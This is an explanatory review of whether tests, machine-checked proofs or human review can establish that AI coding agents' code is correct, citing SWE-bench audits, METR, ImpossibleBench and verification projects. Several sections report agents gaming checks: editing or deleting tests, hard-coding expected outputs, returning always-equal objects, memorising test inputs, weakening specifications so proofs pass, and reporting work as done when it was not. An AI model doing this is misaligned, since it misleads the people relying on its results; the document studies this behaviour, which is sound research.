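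Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as wrong. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches left out the conversion. They passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed a new one that used a number. Such a patch is certainly less robust, but someone who read the issue more strictly might leave its correctness undecided, as Wang and colleagues did for 51 of their 77 patches. Most of the errors seem more serious. Of 100 rejected patches that Yu and colleagues inspected, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

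All three percentages are error shares, meaning the share of approved patches that were wrong. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong patches that were approved, is considerably higher. The top agent in Yu and colleagues' study passed 394 of the 500 tasks and failed 106. The stronger tests showed that 83 of the passing patches were wrong. If all 106 failed patches were also wrong, the original tests accepted 83 of 189 wrong patches, or 44%. A good agent makes few mistakes, so its error share can be fairly low even when the tests miss nearly half of them.

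The researchers in these studies found most of the errors by running code, which gives advocates of testing a strong reply. Wang and colleagues' first step was simply to run existing tests that the benchmark had skipped. On this view, the problem with SWE-bench is that it relies on tests written for another purpose. Its tests come from pull requests, where the developer wanted to confirm one particular repair and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another example from Django, where the test checks a function that makes text safe for web pages but never runs the code that uses that function to process links. A patch can therefore pass even if it leaves out a necessary change to the link code.

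The reply is weaker for the 51 undecided patches. More testing could reveal further differences between two versions, but it could not show which behaviour the users wanted.

### Tests that reject valid work

Tests can also reject correct code. For its 2026 article, OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

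In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue was a request to add support for type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one pull request had fixed three separate problems and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

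The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The flawed tasks among them make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Some of the tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also be flawed.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could recall the developers' solution or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. An agent that recalls such details can pass a test that nobody could pass from the description alone. For instance, the hidden tests for one task required a setting with a specific name, which GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes.

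OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents and a researcher then examined the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. Overly strict tests were again among the main problems. The engineers also found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little of the requested feature, more than twice the share the agents found.

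*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit that relied on Claude to analyse 100 tasks, likewise found many tests that barely checked the required behaviour. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task concerned a condition that should be true when a value is *not* in a list. The original developers had implemented it backwards, and the benchmark had copied their tests from before they noticed the mistake, so an agent that did the work correctly would fail.

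The reply is that people can write better tests. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 original tasks with hand-written checks, which Epoch AI describes as testing observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation. Datacurve compared DeepSWE with SWE-Bench Pro on 30 random tasks from each, using an AI judge to decide which solutions were right. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of right ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's.

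Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival, and an AI judge may make mistakes. But the difference is large, and it fits the explanation that the worst faults come from reusing tests out of context. A team that writes tests for its own requirements should be able to avoid many of these faults, though writing the tests takes time.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would satisfy the people who look after the projects. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. They decided whether to accept each one or request changes, and gave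 their main reason.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which pull requests came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR used this rate as its baseline. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model would get an adjusted score of 50%.

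On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the benchmark's tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

These rejections do not mean that half of the passing patches are wrong. METR separated rejections for failing to solve the problem, for breaking other code, and for poor code quality, such as code that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. The first two reasons concern whether the code works, but the third usually doesn't. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. On many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet failed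 the tests, Claude Opus 4 passed them and maintainers objected only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

Advocates of testing can say that tests were never meant to judge style, and that a team can check many of its conventions automatically with a separate tool. They can add that if a functional objection is valid, the program does the wrong thing on some input, and once a maintainer has identified that input, anyone can write a test for it. The maintainers in this study could not run the projects' tests because METR used old versions of the code. They had to judge mostly by reading, so some of their functional objections may have been mistaken.

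These points are reasonable, but last-minute fussiness doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which a patch met if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches roughly met that standard, and the gap for the agents stayed about as large. A maintainer may also be the only person who knows which input to try.

The models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the figures don't describe current agents. METR found that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this finding depended on which models were included. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of passing review.

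### When the agent works towards the tests

The tests discussed so far have mostly been hidden from the agent. In ordinary projects, the agent can usually see the tests and often edit them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent had to update a set of tests. It could not get one test to work, so it deleted that test and then reported that it had converted the tests.

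*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this kind of behaviour by altering the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. In one task, the agent has to count certain whole numbers in a range. The right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An honest agent should therefore score zero, and any pass counts as cheating.

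GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the version of SWE-bench with one altered expected value per task. On a version whose tests directly contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one altered value, so the rate depends heavily on the setting. Real tasks are rarely impossible, and these rates don't measure how often agents cheat on work they can do honestly.

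Editing the tests was the simplest method and the one the Claude models mainly used. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote code that checked for a particular test's input and returned the expected result, much like the line of code for two £25 items. Others made the program count how often a test had called it, so that it could return different results for the same input. In some cases the agent returned an object coded to count as equal to anything it was compared with.

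*The Memory Trap* (November 2026) ran 348 ImpossibleBench tasks on newer Claude models and found that cheating rates varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 88% of finished runs, Opus 4.8 in 60%, Sonnet 5 in 30% and Fable 5 in 22%. Giving the models notes from earlier, harmless sessions raised these rates to 95%, 95%, 49% and 34%, respectively. An agent that remembers previous work may therefore cheat more than one tested without that memory.

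*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), from October, used a different set of impossible tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of their 240 attempts, and pointed out the contradictory test in 238 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. It obeyed the instruction not to edit the test file, but rewrote its solution to satisfy the bad test. The same model never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, so asking a model what it would do is a poor way to predict its behavior. OpenAI has since released newer models, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat.

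Satisfying a contradictory test may not always be cheating, since some developers treat their tests as the final authority on what the code should do. Doing so without telling them is harder to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of its 103 cases.

An agent can also do well on legitimate tests without building what the user asked for. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-reading tool to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. A correct program should pass both sets, because the specification requires the features to work together.

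Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. But Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gap between visible and hidden results was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000. Instead of a working compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

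Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. The memorised table is clearly an evasion, but an agent that fails to make its features work together may just lack the ability. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of ability explains much of the gap. Either way, the visible test results did not reveal the problem to somebody deciding whether to accept the work.

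Zhong and colleagues tried several defences. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only kept more of that feedback while preventing edits. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing the tests, but it would not have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never changed them.

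Instructions and the option to flag a task for a human can also reduce cheating. On contradictory versions of the short puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt simply asked it to pass the tests, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. A strict prompt made much less difference on the harder SWE-bench tasks. There, letting the model end the task by flagging it for a human cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

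A sensible compromise is to give the agent some read-only tests to work with and keep others hidden for the final decision. The hidden tests stop being useful if a developer keeps telling the agent which ones failed, because the agent can then start working towards those as well. The agent must also be unable to find the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

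### Where the better tests come from

The advocates mostly reply that the tests should be better. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did write better tests, but both started from a correct repair by the project's own developers. Most developers don't have such a reference, and someone who asks an agent for a new feature has none.

Advocates can answer that many changes do have a reference. When an agent reorganises code or translates it into another language, the new version should behave like the old one, so differential testing applies directly. For new features, a developer can often state a property without knowing how to write the program, as in the basket example. Generating tests is also getting cheaper. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they strengthened, compared with $80 for the earlier *UTBoost* method. The agent can write tests itself, although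 it may build the same misunderstanding into the tests and the code.

Testing is therefore most convincing when someone can state the right behaviour independently of the agent and has hidden tests that combine features in realistic ways. Even then, the tests try only some of the possible inputs. A property-based tool might generate a million baskets and still miss one that makes the code fail, so some people want a mathematical proof that covers every possible input.

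## The view that only a machine-checked proof is enough

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Its supporters want such proofs for code written by agents, at least where mistakes have serious consequences.

The case for this view is strongest when nobody trusts the author. A separate program, the proof checker, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the agent will have to try again.

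The proofs can be enormous, but people don't have to read them. According to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), people still have to trust the checker, the mathematical description of how the machine runs programs, and the statement being proved. They only have to establish trust in the first two once, and the third is much shorter than the proof.

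### Sorting a list

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classic algorithms, divides a verified program into the code, the specification and the proof. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the agent writes a specification that the output must be in order.

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since an empty list has no items out of order. The proof is trivial, and the checker would be right to accept it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even that wording is a little loose. If the input is 2, 1, 2 and the output is 1, 2, every value in one list appears in the other, but a 2 has gone missing. A precise specification has two conditions:

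- for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, the item at *i* is no larger than the item at *j*;
- every value occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

Suppose the function takes the input's items one at a time and inserts each into the output just before the first larger item, or at the end if there isn't one. At the start, no items have been taken and the output is empty, so it is in order and holds exactly the items taken so far. Each insertion keeps both of these things true, because everything before the new item is no larger than it and everything after it is larger. So when the items run out, the output is in order and holds exactly the input's items.

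Nothing in this argument depends on the length of the list or the numbers in it, so the proof covers every list.

In Lean and Rocq, two systems for writing proofs, a small core program checks every step. In Dafny and Verus, the developer writes the specification and some hints alongside the code, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. This usually takes less effort, but the solver is a much larger program to trust.

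### No crashes in 123 libraries

The usual objection to this view used to be that proofs take too much work. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort.

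The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and then proved that the compiled programs met them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee that, for inputs under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

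A program with a bug that can crash it has no valid proof of this kind, so Claude sometimes had to patch the library first. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. This is good evidence for the view, because earlier fuzzing, which tests a program on huge numbers of inputs, had missed these errors.

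The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what most of the new proofs show, though. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. Unless the fuzz test also checked the result, a compression library that always returned an empty file could satisfy a no-crash specification, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification.

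The project did include some stronger proofs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, matches the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. A proof could not have replaced this comparison, because people have to observe how the standard interpreter behaves.

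The guarantee also depends on the computer. The no-crash proofs cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, and Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them to a different system library. Leip and colleagues at the security firm Zellic have started writing proofs for the more common x86 processors. Their first published proof of a complete program assumes one specific processor model and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, among other conditions.

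In Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging protocol, on the processor family that most phones use. One of these properties is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.

### How well models write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave ordinary language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of restoring missing hints to Dafny programs, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% includes every program that at least one model solved. The best single model reached about 89%, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and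 Recursive Inference* (2026).

Agents that can run the checker and revise their work do much better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems in Lean. For each problem, the agent gets a description in English and has to write the specification, the code and the proof. In the original evaluation, older models with a ten-minute limit solved one problem. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 151 of the 157 solvable problems.

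*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested only the first step, using 581 harder problems from programming competitions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51–58%, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must write | Result |
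|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Formal specification | Code and proof | 82% Dafny, 44% Verus, 27% Lean |
| Hint restoration in Dafny | Specification and code | Missing proof hints | About 89% (best model) |
| Sosso and colleagues | Description in English | Specification, code and proof | 96% of possible tasks (best agent) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Description in English | Specification | 77.8% (best model) |

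Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current scores are probably higher. But most of the tasks are single functions, far smaller than the work developers give agents. The 96% also depends on the agents' own judgement that their specifications were valid, which the researchers inspected. Agarwal and colleagues instead ran each specification on test cases. When they tried a language model as the judge, it missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught.

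### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The most serious problem for this view is that a proof checker doesn't test whether the specification describes what the user wanted. Sosso and colleagues found errors even in the human-written reference specifications of the CLEVER benchmark, affecting 80 of its 161 problems, and its developers accepted every finding.

Many of the errors were slips in the formal language. In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". For the sorting function, this mistake would turn "if the list has any items, the first is the smallest" into "the list has items and the first is the smallest", which no function can satisfy when the list is empty. Other specifications were too weak.

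The agents found only about half of the flawed specifications while trying to write the proofs. They reported those, often with a counterexample. For most of the others, they wrote code that met the faulty specification and proved that it did. Claude did this for 34 problems and GPT-5.4 for 33.

An agent may also fit the specification to its code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications from a requirement in English and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program, but the models wrote faithful specifications for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

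Some of the other specifications were too weak to expose the bug. More often, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. For example, if a sorting function drops repeated values, the model might write that each value should appear only once in the output. The program then passes with a valid proof. Some unfaithful specifications made verification fail for an unrelated reason, so they did not lead to false approvals.

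Wang, Chen and colleagues tried making the model work out the expected behaviour from the English requirement before using the code, but this didn't fully solve the problem. They also found that a method that reasons about the program in ordinary language was better than the formal approach at predicting whether a program met its requirement, which counts against the view that a formal proof is automatically better evidence.

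Training could make this worse. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They work at Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the method. In one of their examples, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared that *x* was a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

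The same thing happens with published mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers in October 2026, and that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem their paper claimed.

### Gaps around the proof

Proof systems let an author leave a step unproved and come back to it later, by writing "sorry" in Lean or "admit" in other systems. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. These features are useful during development, but an agent can easily use them to make an unfinished proof look complete.

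A dispute over libcrux, a human-written cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, shows how machine-checked proof can go wrong. In *Cryspen Series* (2026), the critic Symbolic Software found an error in libcrux's specification for part of ML-KEM, a standard way of agreeing on encryption keys. The specification described a different function from the one in the standard. A proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed this, but the developers had told the system to accept that module's proofs without checking them. The project's status file still marked the module "yes/yes/yes". The error dated from the first version of the specification in August 2024.

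This gap is probably the easiest to close, because a program can search for unproved steps and extra axioms, as Sosso and colleagues did for the agents' solutions.

It is harder to be sure that the proof is about the program people actually run. If an agent reads code and describes it in Lean, the proof is about the description. Tolmach and Klaus mention a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the database etcd, and Claude essentially gave them the textbook version of etcd's algorithm. Across leading models, such descriptions almost always had valid syntax but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. The projects at Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind avoid this problem by reasoning about the compiled program itself.

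Even then, some of the surrounding software usually remains unproved. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, large verified components stayed free of bugs, but bugs kept appearing in unverified parts, such as the code that connects a library to other programs. It concludes that verified libraries need manual review and testing as much as any others.

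### Software without an agreed specification

People more or less agree on what a sorting function should do, but most requests to coding agents are less clear. The developer who asked "could we paginate?" had not said, and may not have decided, whether they wanted numbered pages or infinite scroll, and no proof could have shown which was right.

Technical components can have the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus note that anyone proving a queue correct must first decide whether the property that matters is memory safety or the order in which items come out, and whether the program is allowed to run out of memory. Proving one property does not establish the others.

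Supporters can reply that a partial specification is still worth having. Anthropic's choice of property was sensible because nobody wants a library to crash on a malformed file, whatever else they want from it. A team can also pick the one property whose failure would do the most harm. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, category.xyz's blockchain developers describe proving that any transaction their system accepts can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and they expect that agents could now do most of such work.

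These replies support using proofs for particular properties, but not the stronger claim that only a proof is enough, because a user who wants working page numbers needs another way to check whether they work.

### Checking the specification

One remedy is to test the specification before relying on it. For the sorting example, a developer could take the input [2, 1, 2] and check that the specification accepts [1, 2, 2] and rejects [], [1, 2] and [2, 1, 2]. The first draft, which required only that the output be in order, would wrongly accept [] and [1, 2].

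Agarwal and colleagues systematically check that a specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and that it rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. In their example, a function has to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that only requires the chosen position to contain 20 will accept the position of the last 20. For the harder problems, they use inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs, and these expose faults that the official tests miss.

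In a test, a specification can seem to reject a wrong output when it has actually ruled out the input, for instance by allowing only lists without repeats. *VerusEval* (2026) therefore gives credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification accepts the corresponding input.

Agents can use test results to repair their specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs, with ordinary tests to catch mistakes. Four of the specifications still had faults in edge cases. After the researchers added tests that were supposed to fail, Claude corrected all four.

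This brings back the need to pick examples, which the proof was supposed to remove. But a specification is often simpler than the code, as with the two conditions for sorting, so a few well-chosen examples can reveal more about it than they would about the code.

The other main remedy is for people to read the specification. In Google DeepMind's Signal project, a person guides the agent that writes the specifications, and separate agents write the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification, so the agents writing proofs can't weaken the specification. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor.

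That is 250 times less to read, but it is still 26,000 lines, and only people who understand both the formal language and the product can review them properly. Half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong, even though they were far shorter and people had written them carefully for a published benchmark.

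## The view that a person who understands the code must approve it

On this view, a coding agent's change should not enter a project until a person has read, understood and approved it. Tests and proofs can inform that person's decision but can't replace it.

One argument for this view is that neither tests nor proofs can show whether the written specification matches what the user wanted. People who know a project know many requirements that nobody would think to put in a request, such as that one customer must never see another's orders. METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests, partly because the code ignored the project's conventions.

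A person can also be held accountable for the approval. Nobody can discipline an agent for a careless approval, and when the code fails at night, an engineer has to repair it. The software engineer Addy Osmani asks how that engineer will manage if the original author can't explain why the code works. Reviewers seem to share the concern. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Of these, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a main reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

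The argument is strongest when the reviewer is the person who wanted the change, but the reviewer is often someone else. GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task, which keeps people from casually approving their own requests. As a result, the deciding approval may come from a colleague who knows the code well but knows the purpose of the change only from a short description.

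### What a careful reader notices

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers programmed with an AI assistant. In one of them, the assistant wrote the part of a website that lets users update their profiles. The code took the user's identity from the request instead of from the server's record of who had logged in. Anyone could therefore change another user's profile by putting that user's ID in the request.

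A test that logs in as Alice, changes Alice's address and checks the result would pass. The participant saw immediately, without any hint, that nothing in the code checked who was making the request. Once a reader has noticed this, it is easy to write a test that logs in as Alice, tries to change Bob's profile and checks that the request is refused.

Reviewers also follow particular cases through the code. In the example of the shop whose checkout wrongly applied the discount to each item, a careful reader might follow a basket of two £25 items to the checkout and see that the discount function receives £25 twice instead of the £50 total. The reader might also wonder about delivery charges and ask the shop. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.2% of respondents said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was what most often convinced them to approve an AI-written change, compared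 with 28.5% for human-written changes, where they relied more on test coverage. For AI-written changes, they also gave higher priority to inspecting the tests, checking the surrounding code and running the change on their own machines, and they more often rewrote part of the difficult logic themselves.

These are questionnaire answers, and people may be less careful at work than they report. In the 14 observed sessions, only one other participant found a security problem that the task had not mentioned, by asking the assistant whether there was anything else to worry about. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. They may have been less guarded because they were programming with an assistant, not formally reviewing a colleague's pull request. But a developer who accepts an agent's work at the end of a session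 is in much the same position.

### Experiments on human review

Researchers studied how well people judge machine-written code long before current agents existed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Le and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from automatic repair tools. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 62.4% of the patches. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 47 participants an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks. Those participants wrote less secure code than the others and were more confident that it was secure.

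Psychologists call one likely cause automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check it less. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, divides the resulting errors into two types. A reviewer may accept something wrong the system suggested, such as a duplicated routine, or miss something the system left out, such as a test.

Few recent experiments give developers code with known faults and count how many they miss. The clearest figure is still the false approval rate of nearly half among the students in Wen and colleagues' study, but it is a poor estimate for professionals working on their own projects.

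*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on what makes such mistakes more likely. The researchers asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit that a reviewer can accept with one click. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect and did not reliably change the effect of complexity.

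This casts doubt on the idea that developers will be careful as long as they know an AI wrote the code. It also makes Wen and colleagues' result more worrying, because their model's wrong programs became harder to read after training. If training for approval produces more tangled code, reviewers will probably approve more of its mistakes, whether or not it is labelled as AI-written.

An earlier laboratory study by Tang, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) was more favourable to labels. In it, 28 developers validated and repaired AI-written code, and those who knew where the code came from did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the developers worked on short fragments, and that a label may stop attracting attention once nearly every change carries it. At some firms, nearly every change would already carry one.

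The agent's explanation may matter more than the label. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals up to 75 minutes to review patches for four real security vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, participants compared a patch written by GPT-4o with one written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which passed the relevant tests, then chose one and explained their choice. Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that had a clear explanation of how they removed the vulnerability, kept the existing functionality and looked easy to install.

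The researchers then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two patches, and let them choose again. There were signs that people tended to switch to the supposedly human patch, and some gave that as their reason, but most ignored the information. This differs from Singh and colleagues' result on labels, perhaps because Iannone and colleagues revealed the supposed author separately and immediately asked participants to choose again.

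Iannone and colleagues measured which patch participants preferred, not whether they missed faults, and participants had to pick one even if they disliked both. A clear explanation is also a good reason to prefer one of two patches that pass the tests. But an agent can improve its explanation without improving its code, so training on such preferences would reward better explanations as well as better code.

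But more explanation can raise people's trust in an AI reviewer without making them follow its recommendations more often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 participants accept or reject real pull requests with help from an AI reviewer. Participants saw the AI's recommendation alone, with its comments, or with both its comments and further explanations next to the relevant lines. They reported the most trust with the full explanations (3.99 out of 5), but they followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they saw only the comments with it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have led people to question the AI more. The recommendation could be wrong, so how often people followed it doesn't show which version led to better decisions. The explanations also came from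 a reviewer, which has less reason to flatter the code than the agent that wrote it.

### More code than people can read

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. So at many firms, the person who approves a change may not fully understand it.

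The survey also suggests why. Half of the respondents said each developer had been opening at least 25% more pull requests since their firm adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown. 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from the impression that human reviewers are overwhelmed.

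Data from firms' own records show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzes about 300 million work events from 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares the change in output at firms that adopted AI tools with the change over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. The difference is the effect of adoption if output in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

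After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the number of tasks and larger projects that teams completed in their planning software. Both rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Larger tasks could have hidden a real gain, but the tasks did not seem to have grown. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

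Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become the bottleneck. This is partly to the reviewers' credit, since they evidently did not approve everything they were given. The extra revisions could mean that the agents' code was worse, that reviewers had become stricter, or both. The study measures how much work firms finished, not how many faults got through, so it doesn't show whether the slower reviews were good.

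A separate study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by researchers at MIT and Wharton found a much wider gap. According to IT Brew, agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%.

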